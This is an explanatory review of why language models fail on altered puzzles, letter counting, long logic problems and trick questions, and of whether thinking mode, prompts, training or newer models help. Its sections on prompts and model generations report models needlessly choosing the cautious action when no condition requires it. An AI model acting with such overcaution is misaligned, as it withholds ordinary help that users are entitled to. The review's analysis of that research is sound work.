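A model can also commit early to a method. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, took small models that had learned from DeepSeek's larger ones and forced them to begin their reasoning with a particular word. "Okay" and "Alright" led to long reasoning in which the model went back to check its steps. Other openings, such as "To", led to short, direct solutions. The openings that led to checking gave more accurate answers on maths benchmarks.

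The most relevant test used sums in an unfamiliar number base, such as 6 + 3 in base 7, where the answer is written 12 (one seven and two ones). These sums resemble altered puzzles because adding "in base 7" changes the answer to a familiar question. The models usually answered directly, and making them start with "Okay" raised accuracy by up to 60%. On questions such as the capital of France, answering directly worked better, but the models tended to reason at length.

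Nguyen and colleagues blame the training data, which mixed both styles without showing when to use each. They support this with a toy problem in which a model has to follow a chain of sums to a target. When the worked examples ran forwards, the first step was a choice between two branches, and nothing earlier in the text showed which was right. The trained models became very confident about that step even when they chose the wrong branch. When the examples ran backwards from the target, there was no such choice, and the models soon got nearly everything right.

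Both experiments are interventions, so they show cause and effect in the models tested. Those models had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and none of the tests used altered puzzles. Frontier models may be better at selecting a suitable approach.

### Letters inside tokens

In an example from Dang and colleagues, the model receives the word "strawberry" as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry". These tokens don't directly show the model that "str" contains one "r" and "berry" contains two.

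Tokenization can't fully explain miscounted letters, because models learn how their tokens are spelled. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were single tokens, it got 99.9% of them right. Models seem to have trouble using the spelling without first writing it out. In the letter-counting test, DeepSeek-R1 was right 55.8% of the time when it guessed immediately and 99.2% of the time when it reasoned first.

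Malek and colleagues compared counting a letter with counting a word. These are the results on their shorter passages, where a model passed if any of its five attempts was right:

| Model | One word | One letter |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 95% | 5% |

The paper says that every model did much worse at counting letters than counting words, but o1 was perfect at both. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of tokens, because a letter usually occurs many more times in a passage than a word does, so counting it takes longer and offers more chances for error. Putting a space between the letters, so that each becomes its own token, would test the explanation more directly.

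Even when a model counts letters, the answer it gives depends partly on how probable that answer is. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly, then answered 30 again when there were 29. The number 30 is much more common than 29 in ordinary text.

Hidden letters don't explain the failures on altered puzzles. The edits change whole words or numbers, which the model receives as directly as the rest of the prompt, and it often restates them correctly before making a mistake. Replacing the chameleons with football fans also wouldn't give the model any more access to the letters.

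### Small errors add up

The chance of an error grows with the number of steps in a solution, just as it does with the number of constraints in a prompt. If one wrong step spoils the result, a 100-step solution succeeds only 37% of the time at 99% accuracy per step, and about 90% of the time at 99.9%. A model can therefore look flawless on short tasks but unreliable on long ones that require the same skills.

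Malek and colleagues tested this with logic problems that a program can generate at any length. Each problem has a formula, such as "(P and Q) or not R", and four lists showing which letters are true. The model has to find the list that makes the whole formula true. The program makes formulas deeper by nesting smaller ones inside them.

Guessing gets a quarter of these problems right, so the raw scores flatter the models. If a model either works out the answer or picks at random, the share it works out is (score − 0.25)/0.75. The table gives both figures for o1, averaged over two versions of the task:

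| Depth | Score | Estimated share worked out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| 8 | 76.5% | 68.7% |
| 12 | 39.0% | 18.7% |

A constant error rate per step can explain this fall only if the number of steps grows much faster than the depth. If tripling the depth only tripled the steps, o1 should still solve 0.987³, or 96%, of the deepest problems. But an operator such as "and" joins two smaller formulas, so each added level can double a formula's size. A formula with every branch filled has 16 letters at depth 4 and 4,096 at depth 12, which is 256 times as many. If the steps grow in proportion, the predicted accuracy is 0.987²⁵⁶, or about 3%. The estimate of 18.7% lies between these two predictions. The results are compatible with small errors adding up, but a proper test would compare accuracy with the number of operations in each formula.

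Malek and colleagues present accumulating errors as a hypothesis and describe other possible causes. Instead of evaluating the formula, models sometimes tried to rule out options with a shortcut that works only when the formula is small. A model that stops evaluating the formula and guesses would show the same decline as one that makes occasional errors.

Some of the other results need a different explanation. Adding 60 irrelevant sentences to word problems based on chains of deductions lowered DeepSeek R1's score at all four levels of difficulty, from 75% to 50% on the easiest. The solutions had no more steps than before, so R1 had probably overlooked facts it needed. On another task, choosing the negation of a formula written with single letters, R1 scored 15% at depth 4 and 82% at depth 12. The 15% score was below chance on the easiest problems, which suggests a fault in the answer format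 or the marking rather than in the model's logic.

Accumulated errors may help explain why models break constraints in long documents, but they can't explain the failures on altered puzzles. Most of the alterations shorten the solution, which leaves fewer steps where a model could make a mistake, so accuracy should rise.

### Partly learned sub-skills

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) investigates why a model's abilities are uneven in the first place, which the causes described so far don't explain. It uses a simple game, small enough to measure exactly. Each board has five slots, and each of four moves adds a number to one slot. A board counts as low, middle or high depending on the total in its first slot. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low one turns it off, and a middle one leaves it unchanged. The switch's position sets the odds for the next board.

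Tsiokos trained a small neural network to predict those odds, which depend only on the first slot's total, and then used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates a quantity from a network's internal numbers. Before the network was trained, the probe could read any given slot's total on roughly 24% to 37% of boards. After training, it could read the first slot's total on 97% to 98% of boards and the others on only 5% to 10%. In another version of the game, where any slot might matter, the probe could read each of the five totals on 88% to 95% of boards after training.

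The networks' average error was tiny, and they had learned the total well enough for most purposes, but even a small error can change the answer when the total is near a boundary between categories. In three runs of a related experiment, each testing 24,435 boards, the networks put 473 boards in all in the wrong category. Of those, 433 had a total within one unit of a boundary, although such boards make up less than 4% of the whole.

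Further experiments showed that having a sub-skill isn't enough. Tsiokos trained networks to report the totals as well as predict the odds. When he fed the reported totals into the part that makes the prediction, misread boards fell from 331, 725 and 637 in the three runs to 117, 43 and 39. Networks could also lose a skill when he trained them further on the prediction alone. Some that had computed the totals correctly on all 1,555 test cases got only 393, 5 and 518 right after a single update with a standard training method. When he kept the prediction training from changing the part of the network that computes the totals, all 1,555 stayed correct.

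The study fairly summarizes its main finding as the network acquiring a "jagged version" of the lower skill, but the unneeded totals were still partly present after they became "less readable". A more flexible probe could recover them about 38% of the time, down from about 60% before training. The networks have around 40,000 parameters and process no language, and each condition was run only three times. Tsiokos also devised the theory that inspired the task, and he says its extension to larger systems has yet to be tested.

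This mechanism is possible in language models, but there is no direct evidence for it. Predicting text about errands might depend on distances more often than on where the car is, so a model trained on such text might represent the distance better, but nobody has measured whether it does.

### Which cause fits which failure?

The table lists the explanation that best fits each situation. In most rows, the evidence for the general mechanism is stronger than the evidence that it causes that particular failure.

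| Situation | Likely cause | Intervention | Correlation or conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered puzzle | Familiar text brings back a common, stored answer | Retelling the puzzle raises accuracy; planting wrong answers lowers it in letter counting | Better memory of a riddle goes with more errors on its altered version |
| Meaning-preserving rewording | Less common wording is harder to process | Improbable input lowers accuracy on ciphers | No study has linked the errors on paraphrases to how rare the wording is |
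| Unstated condition | A prominent cue favours the usual advice | Changing the distance to the car wash changes the answer | The cue's influence may come from how often training text pairs it with that advice |
| Instruction constraint | Different for each constraint: hidden letters, habit or accumulated slips | Turning on thinking mode helps with counting and planning | Attention to the constraints is higher in wrong maths answers |

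On altered puzzles, favoring probable answers, recalling memorized ones and guessing early may all be descriptions of the same process. A famous answer is common in the training text, so the model memorizes it and guesses it as soon as it reads the question. The experiments separate these explanations only in other tasks.

Failures on reworded problems have the least satisfactory explanation. Input probability had only a modest effect on cipher performance, and it doesn't obviously account for Claude Sonnet 4.6 making mistakes on a reversed inequality that GPT-4o handled without error. Failures on scrambled text are easier to explain, because scrambling breaks up the usual tokens and adds many decoding steps, but no experiment has separated those two effects.

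The car wash intervention changes the prompt, not the training. It shows that distance influences the answer, but not how the model came to give distance so much weight. To test that, researchers would have to train models on texts that differ in how often they pair short distances with walking, then ask each model about errands that need the car.

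## Do longer reasoning, better prompts or newer models remove the failures?

If a model answers from memory or follows a prominent cue, more time to reason, a better prompt or further training might prevent this. Researchers have tried all three, and developers have released several generations of models since the first experiments.

### Thinking mode

The cleanest way to test thinking mode is to run the same model with it on and off. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) did this with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 short questions meant to be easy for people. One asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider. Thinking mode raised GPT-5.4's score from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude's from 77.3% to 80.3%.

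The questions are of 20 types, and the effect differed between them. These are the largest changes, in percentage points:

| Type of question | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A remark is really a request or sarcasm | +26.7 | +33.3 |
| The question already contains the answer | +20.0 | +20.0 |
| The conditions would make a test invalid | +20.0 | 0.0 |
| An object has to be present, as at the car wash | +13.3 | −6.7 |
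| A word such as "exactly" is easy to misread | +13.3 | −20.0 |
| The obvious tool is the one that is broken | +6.7 | +20.0 |
| A stereotype suggests the wrong answer | 0.0 | +20.0 |
| Nested negatives or exceptions | −13.3 | 0.0 |
| Common intuitions about physics are wrong | −26.7 | 0.0 |

Tang writes that each model answered every question ten times, but the totals are 300 answers per model, or three per question. Each question type has five questions, so every figure in the table is based on 15 answers, and one answer is worth 6.7 points. A single question that goes from always wrong to always right raises the score by 20 points. Tang concludes that long reasoning can lead a model to abandon a correct first answer, but the drops of 20 and 26.7 points are only three and four answers out of 15. Only the gain on requests and sarcasm appears in both models and is too large to come from one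 question.

The overall gain from thinking mode is doubtful too. When Tang tested the models on a Chinese translation, thinking mode lowered GPT-5.4's score from 70.7% to 65.7% and Claude's from 83.3% to 80.0%. Averaged over the two languages, neither model's score improved.

Thinking mode did more harm on Jang and colleagues' altered puzzles, where it lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 30 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 20. Its effect on rewordings also depends on the model. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score how well a recorded series of actions carries out an instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores more stable when the instruction was paraphrased, but it made Claude Sonnet 4.6's less stable. When instructions include constraints, thinking mode tends to help with counting and planning but hurt exact formatting.

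Thinking mode seems to help much more in the results Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report, where a "thinking" version of ChatGPT solved about twice as many of their altered puzzles as a "non-thinking" version. But the two scores are exactly those of o3 and GPT-4o, so they compare two different models.

### A prompt for the car wash

Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of six conditions. The most useful addition to the prompt was STAR, a job-interview method that has the model write down the situation, task, action and result in that order.

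| Added to the question | Runs recommending driving, of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 |
| The role and facts about the user | 6 |
| The role and the four steps | 17 |
| The role, the four steps and the facts | 19 |
| All of these and further background | 20 |

The model usually still recommended walking when it was given only the facts, which included that the user's car was parked in the driveway. The four steps clearly made a difference. The gaps between the last three rows are small enough to be due to chance, although Jo credits each extra layer with its own share of the improvement.

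Jo thinks the task step produces the correct answers. When the prompt included the role and the four steps, the model described the task in terms of the car in all 17 correct answers, and in terms of what the person had to do in the three wrong ones. But writing that the task is to get the car to the car wash practically answers the question already, so this pattern doesn't show that the step caused the correct answers.

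The follow-up study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, put the same four steps into the prompt of InterviewMate, a real interview-coaching product. That prompt is more than 60 lines long. With the original short prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 runs. With the long prompt, it recommended driving in 0 of 20 runs for one user profile and 6 of 20 for another.

Jo attributes the failure to the order in which the model writes its answer. The long prompt includes the instruction to "lead with specifics", which may make the model state a conclusion before working through the steps. In a separate trial, the model first recommended walking, then wrote out the steps, including that the car had to be there, and ended by telling the user to drive.

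That trial doesn't seem typical. In the 40 runs with the long prompt, Jo's scoring program found only seven answers that mentioned the need for the car. If the steps worked but came too late, most of the wrong answers should have mentioned that need. The long prompt also makes the model play a job candidate and answer in 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps. An experiment that changed only the order of reasoning and conclusion would be a better test.

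Jo never gave Sonnet 4.6 the question without the four steps, so it might have scored perfectly without them. Neither study includes an errand for which walking is the right answer, so the prompts may only have made the model more likely to recommend driving for any errand.

### Prompts that only add caution

A prompt can raise a benchmark score without making the model better at telling when a condition applies. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a model chooses the cautious action 70% of the time when a condition requires it and 30% of the time when nothing does. A new prompt raises both rates by 20 points, to 90% and 50%. On a benchmark where the condition always applies, the score rises from 70% to 90%. But the model's selectivity, the difference between the two rates, is still 40 points, and its accuracy on an equal mix of both kinds of question is still 70%.

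Li and colleagues therefore tested prompts on their 100 minimal pairs, where they could measure both rates. They tried three prompts on four models and fixed these twelve comparisons in advance. One prompt told the model to think step by step, another to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to be met, and another to break the goal into steps or resources. The table shows the change in selectivity:

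| Model | Think step by step | List conditions | Break down the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 |

If no prompt had any effect, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one of twelve independent comparisons would look significant at the usual 5% level. After the researchers corrected for this, only DeepSeek R1's gain of 0.041 remained significant. The same prompt seems to have made GPT-OSS-120B worse, but that result was not significant after the correction.

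Listing the conditions also made DeepSeek R1 slightly more cautious. It chose the cautious action 2.6 points more often when the condition applied and 3.6 points more often when it didn't. A test that included only cases where the condition applied would have recorded an improvement. A fourth prompt, which the researchers kept out of the main comparison, asked the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. This prompt raised R1's rate of needlessly choosing the cautious action by 31 points and cut its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, while its accuracy where the condition applied hardly changed.

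These results are hard to reconcile with Jo's, in which the four steps raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a similar question by 85 points. GPT-5.4 had often missed the condition only on the 16 pairs where something has to be present. Each of the three prompts raised its accuracy where the condition applied by 0.4 points over all 100 pairs, which works out to about 2.5 points on those 16.

The answer format may be part of the reason. Li and colleagues required the choice on the first line, so a model that wasn't using thinking mode had to choose before writing out any steps, which is the order Jo considers harmful. DeepSeek R1 always reasons before it answers, which might explain why a prompt could help it, but GPT-OSS-120B also reasons first and didn't benefit.

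A result from the researchers' larger test, in which models answered 500 prompts in free form, fits this explanation. Listing the conditions raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten runs, from 71.8% to 82.4% where the condition applied and from 58.9% to 70.9% where it didn't. Extra caution would have raised one share and lowered the other. But this strict score can exaggerate small gains. If a model's accuracy on every prompt rose from 96% to 97%, the share it got right in all ten runs would rise from 66% to 74%. The two versions of each prompt also differ in more than the condition, and Li and colleagues say they can't tell which difference between the two tests explains why the results disagree.

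For Llama 4 Scout, the prompt raised the same strict score from 51.2% to 57.8% over all 500 prompts, but lowered it from 66.9% to 57.0% on the prompts where a condition applied. The model had become less cautious, which the overall score did not show.

Users can also state the missing condition in the prompt. When the researchers added a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry", accuracy on questions where the condition applied rose from 80% to 97% for Llama 4 Scout and from 92% to 97% for GPT-5.4. An irrelevant clause of similar length, about the colour of the couch's cover, made almost no difference. But users can add the condition only if they have noticed it, and those who have may not need the model's help.

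### Prompts for altered puzzles

Anthropic's old instruction to quote every premise of a classic puzzle was a prompt of this sort. The longer prompt of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, which forbids memorised solutions and unstated assumptions, also allows the model to reply that it can't solve the problem because information is missing. These are the results for the five open models:

| Model | Altered puzzles solved before | With the prompt |
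|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7% | 56.4% |
| Phi | 32.2% | 38.3% |
| Llama | 30.9% | 35.6% |
| InternLM | 26.8% | 36.9% |
| Mistral | 22.1% | 27.5% |

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also mention a gain of about 10% for commercial models but don't give separate scores. They refined the wording by trying it on benchmark problems. If those problems included these puzzles, the gains would be somewhat inflated.

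The scores cover only the altered puzzles, so they don't show how the prompt affects the originals. Telling a model not to assume standard interpretations could make it too literal, just as the car-wash prompts could make it too cautious. Many of the original riddles depend on an inventive reading, so a more literal model could get them wrong even as it improved on the altered versions.

### Training

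Training can teach a model to solve a particular puzzle, but it is less clear how much that helps with variations of the puzzle. Models trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles usually also got better at versions with a different number of people, but the small Llama model that learned the Alice problem still did badly when Bob was added to the problem.

*MatheMagic* (2025) comes closer to training on altered puzzles. A model gets eight examples of a maths task with changed rules and has to infer the new rule. The researchers trained a model on 2,500 such sets for each type of change. Its accuracy on the training data rose by as much as 60.6%, but it largely failed on new examples of the same tasks. When they trained it on eight types of change and tested it on another, the only clear improvement was 31.3%, on a very simple rule.

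The researchers compared only their own training settings and took these results from the ones that did best on separate data, so they go too far in inferring that other approaches wouldn't generalise better. All their training examples also came from a single random seed, so more varied examples might have worked better.

Training on several types of puzzle seems to help with those types. *PuzzleCraft* (2025) trained an image-capable model on jigsaws, rotated pictures or patch-fitting puzzles. Training on one type improved the model's score on that type but made it worse at the others than before. Training on a mix of all three improved its scores on all three, but this doesn't show that it could solve a fourth type.

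Another approach is to reward models for consistency. *RoParQ* (2025) trained small models to answer paraphrased questions consistently, which made them at least as stable as much larger models. It measures consistency by how much accuracy varies between phrasings, so a model that was equally wrong under every phrasing would get a perfect score. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) avoids this by rewarding a model when its reasoning leads to the same correct answer after the multiple-choice options have been shuffled. This added 2.2 points on video questions and 1.5 on maths compared with ordinary training on right answers. The paper suggests paraphrases as a next step.

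Consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer to similar questions, may also teach it to ignore small edits, including those that change the answer to a famous puzzle. To reduce this risk, the training data could include both rewordings that leave the answer unchanged and near-identical questions with different answers. A fair test would use types of puzzle that the model hadn't trained on.

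### Comparing generations

To show that newer models do better, a test has to stay the same while the models change. Several of the benchmarks include an older and a newer model from one developer:

| Study | Measure | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malek and colleagues | Altered puzzles | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 27.8% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 48.5% |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | Altered puzzles | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46.3% | Claude Sonnet 4, 54.4% |
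| Fascendini and colleagues | Altered riddles | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 47.0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 86.0% |
| Fascendini and colleagues | Altered riddles | GPT-4.1, 46.1% | GPT-5.4, 43.3% |
| Tang | Short trick questions | GPT-4o, 39.7% | GPT-5.4, 70.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Unstated condition applies | GPT-5.2, 85.8% | GPT-5.4, 84.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Condition doesn't apply | GPT-5.2, 64.0% | GPT-5.4, 78.2% |
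| Li and colleagues | Selectivity on minimal pairs | DeepSeek R1, 0.84 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.88 |

Newer models usually score higher, but by very different amounts. Without thinking mode, GPT-5.4 is far ahead of GPT-4o on Tang's questions, yet no better than GPT-4.1 on altered riddles. It improves on GPT-5.2 almost entirely by being less needlessly cautious, which a benchmark made up only of car-wash questions would not have shown. The two DeepSeek scores are too close to tell apart. The newest results in the table date from July 2026, so later models may do better.

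A newer model can also make new errors even when its average score is higher. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 altered puzzles that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed, but it failed 25 that the older model had solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in six. The evidence that o3 improves on GPT-4o is much stronger, because o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o had failed and failed only three that GPT-4o had solved.

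### When a published failure disappears

A new model may pass an old test because it has learned the answers. When a failure becomes famous, people post the question with the right answer and an explanation. A developer who gathers new training text from the web is likely to collect some of those posts. The model can then learn that one drives to a car wash, just as it learned that the surgeon is the boy's mother.

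New questions can separate general improvement from improvement specific to a published set. In an invented example, an older model gets 20% of the published questions right and 25% of a new set of the same type, while a newer model gets 90% and 40%. The newer model has gained 70 points on the published questions but only 15 on the new ones, so about 55 points of its progress seem to be specific to the published set. The comparison needs the older model because the new questions may be harder or easier than the published ones.

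A program can generate new questions, as *MatheMagic* does, but a model may learn the template, as the small Llama model seems to have done with Alice's family. People can also retell known puzzles in a new setting, as Malek and colleagues did. If a newer model solves the published chameleon puzzle but fails the retelling about football fans, it has probably memorized the published version.

Minimal pairs offer some protection against memorized answers even after a question becomes famous, because a model that has merely learned to say "drive" will get one question in the pair right and the other wrong. The protection weakens once both questions are public. Li and colleagues stored a digital fingerprint of each batch of questions before any model answered it, so others can check that they didn't edit the questions after seeing the results. But they are releasing the pairs, and the fingerprints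 can't stop later models from training on them.

Keeping a test private avoids that problem, but outsiders then can't check the questions for errors like those found in several of these benchmarks. The test also isn't fully secret if the model runs on its developer's computers, because every test run sends the questions there. Questions written after a model's release don't need to be kept secret to test that model, as long as it can't search the web, but testing the next model requires new ones.

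## Can people predict where a model will fail?

Newer models make fewer mistakes, but users still have to decide which answers to check. We often judge whether a person can do a task by what else they can do. A teacher who sees a pupil solve a quadratic equation doesn't then test whether the pupil can add. This inference works because people mostly find the same things hard, so when someone succeeds at a hard task, that is good evidence that they can do easier ones.

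Claude Opus 4.6 solved Knuth's open problem but got about two-thirds of the altered riddles wrong. Someone using the same reasoning would have expected it to answer the riddles easily, because they contain no trick.

### What people infer from one answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how seeing a model's answer to one question changes people's predictions about another. People in an online survey estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

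For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. To find pairs where they would, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict people's reactions. Its predictions suggest that people are more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (a 46% chance on average) than after a right one (32%).

People were sometimes misled when they used Llama 2 70B's answer to one question to predict how it would do on another. In one pair of questions, the model correctly worked out which position a football player held after a series of swaps. This made people more confident that it would correctly answer a nearly identical question with different positions, but it got that question wrong. In another pair, it calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed a line of basic arithmetic.

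Such inferences can make a more capable model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits will ask it only arithmetic questions, and all its answers will be right. If the user concludes that the second model can do any maths and asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

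Vafa and colleagues tested eight models for this effect. If *b* is people's estimated confidence that a model will get a question right, the model earns *b* points for a right answer and α(1 − *b*) for a wrong one. The weight α depends on how sure users must be before they rely on the model. It is 1 for a user who needs to be 50% sure and 99 for one who needs to be 99% sure. After scaling to a maximum of 1, four of the models scored as follows:

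| Model | User needs to be 50% sure | User needs to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models by the lower standard and last by the higher one. The second column is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that larger models can give people false confidence. At α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people were about the questions a model got wrong. That confidence was a little over 60% for every model, and GPT-4 and Alpaca differed by only one or two points, which could be chance with 500 sampled pairs of questions. The confidence figures are also BERT's predictions of how confident people would be after seeing a single earlier answer, whereas regular users see many.

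The individual failures are better evidence that the inference can go wrong. They don't show how often it does with current models.

### Are easy questions safe?

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for a level of difficulty at which users could stop checking the models' answers. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule. They rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, using human participants' estimates of the percentage of people who would get it wrong. For example, unscrambling "efe" scored 18, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" ("quoting") scored 50.

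These ratings predicted the models' errors. Accuracy fell as questions became harder, and the correlation was high except for the BLOOM models on addition. But models also failed on easy questions. None of Meta's LLaMA models reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level, and GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions.

Even when errors correlate strongly with difficulty, there may be no range of difficulty in which a model is reliable. If a model got 10% of easy questions wrong and 60% of hard ones, difficulty would help predict errors, but a user who trusted every easy answer would still be wrong one time in ten. Zhou and colleagues write that there is no range in which errors are improbable. This slightly overstates their results, because they also report that GPT-4 was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty.

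They also found that early models often avoided answering, while GPT-4 almost never did. Correct answers became more common, but so did plausible wrong ones. The older models weren't necessarily more cautious, though. Much of their "avoidance" was text that didn't amount to an answer, but users could at least see that it was useless.

In a second experiment, people judged whether models' answers were correct. They seldom accepted wrong answers to easy additions and to many of the anagrams, which are easy to check. On the other questions, they accepted so many wrong answers that no level of difficulty was safe. They could tell when a question was hard, but weren't suspicious enough of the answer. Most participants weren't experts, so specialists might do better in their own fields.

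### Reasoning models

The 2024 study didn't include reasoning models. In an online follow-up, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues show that o1-preview unscrambled the 19 letters of "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". They call their examples anecdotal, and they selected them to show failures, so the examples don't indicate how common the problem is.

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026), the closest newer test, uses 339 maths questions from Korea's national college entrance exam, for which the exam authority publishes the share of students who answered wrongly. When models answered with little or no working, that share explained 27% of the variation in their average accuracy from question to question. When they reasoned more, it explained 18%. Some of the comparisons also used a different version of the model, so reasoning may not account for the whole change.

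Models with nearly the same accuracy could fail on different kinds of questions. Some mostly missed questions that students also found hard, while others solved the hardest questions and missed easier ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting, had few failures to predict. It scored 99.4%, or about two errors in 339 questions. The study leaves out the easiest questions because the exam authority doesn't publish their error rates, but a range of difficulty in which people could safely rely on a model would be most likely there.

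On other tasks, how hard people find a question is a better guide to whether a model will fail. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) covers 160 questions about inferring the likeliest explanation. After adjusting for prompt length, the correlation between people's and models' accuracy was 0.668, or about 45% of the variation. People got 82.5% right on the questions that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly and 47.8% on those it missed. These figures and people's overall average of 78.8% imply that R1 missed only about 17 questions, so the 47.8% is imprecise.

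The type of model also matters. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), which uses deliberately confusing code, small reasoning models tended to fail on the same tasks as people, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47. Models trained for coding or following instructions showed almost no such tendency.

Users can also underestimate a model if they expect it to fail on problems that people find hard. *The Shared Word* (2026) reports that models generally did better on Dutch word puzzles that more people had solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest setting, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts had missed. The researchers couldn't find a single reason for the difference.

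A long wait for an answer may mean only that people would find the question hard, even if a user takes it as a sign of trouble. In the Korean exam, models wrote about 100 more tokens for each extra percentage point of students who had failed a question. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, the length of its reasoning became more closely tied to how hard people find a question than to the model's own chance of failing.

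Odd wording isn't a reliable sign that a model will fail either. On the impossible tasks written by Wu and colleagues, such as filling an electric car with petrol, how natural a prompt sounded barely correlated with how hard it was for models (−0.06). However, nearly all the prompts sounded fairly natural, so this is weak evidence about very strange ones.

### A model of jaggedness

Jaggedness, the unevenness of a model's abilities across tasks that people find about equally hard, would matter less if users could see where the model was weak. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) treats jaggedness as a problem of missing information. The paper is economic theory and contains no measurements of real language models.

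Gans places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The model knows the right answers at scattered points and has to estimate the answers in between. For a task at *x*, between known points *a* and *b*, the expected squared error is

(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*)/(*b* − *a*)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. It is 0.5 in the middle of a 2-unit gap and 2 in the middle of an 8-unit gap.

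He compares this to a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

If known points are scattered at random, the gap a user lands in is, on average, twice as wide as the average gap. A benchmark that counts every gap once will make the model look safer than it is in use. A benchmark that sampled the questions users actually ask would avoid this error.

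Suppose a user can tolerate an average span of up to 6 metres. A user who can't see the supports should stay off the bridge, because its average span is 6.8 metres. One who can see them can still use the bridge safely by crossing only the 2-metre spans.

Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The average a walker experiences drops to 3.4 metres, so even the first user can now cross. But if a riskier job lowers the limit to 3 metres, that user still has to stay off, although the plain average of 2.5 metres looks safe. The long spans are still four times as long as the short ones, and the user still can't tell which is which. In this sense, average quality can rise without making it easier to judge a particular question.

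Users can learn where a model works by trying it, but Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways at once. People who have learned not to use a model for a task may never discover that a new version of the model can do it.

Two of his assumptions are too favourable to the technology. He assumes that a larger system is never worse at any task, but Claude Sonnet 4 failed 25 altered puzzles that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved. He also assumes that extra reasoning always reduces error, but thinking mode lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on altered puzzles by 30 points. Failures are therefore harder for real users to predict than his model implies, because what they learned about one version or setting may be wrong for another.

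### Checking 5% of the answers

A made-up example shows how much it helps to know where the errors are. Two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 95% right. The first gets all 50 questions on one topic wrong, and the user knows which topic. The second makes its errors at random. The user has time to check 50 answers and always recognises a mistake.

| | Fails on a known topic | Fails at random |
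|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before checking | 50 | 50 |
| Errors found in 50 checks | 50 | 2.5 on average |
| Errors left | 0 | 47.5 on average |

A benchmark would give both models the same score. But after the user's checks, the first model has no errors left, while the second still has nearly all of its errors. The user would have to check 90% of the second model's answers to find 90% of its errors.

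A user who didn't know the first model's weak topic could probably find it. Fifty random checks have about a 92% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), and two errors on the same topic would be a strong clue. The user could then check the answers on that topic among the next 1,000. With the second model, finding one error doesn't help the user find the next.

Real models are somewhere in between. If a model got 30% of the questions that people find hardest wrong, checking 50 of those questions would find 15 of its 50 errors. That is six times as many as checking 50 random questions would find, but it would still miss the other 35.

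### Safeguards designed for people

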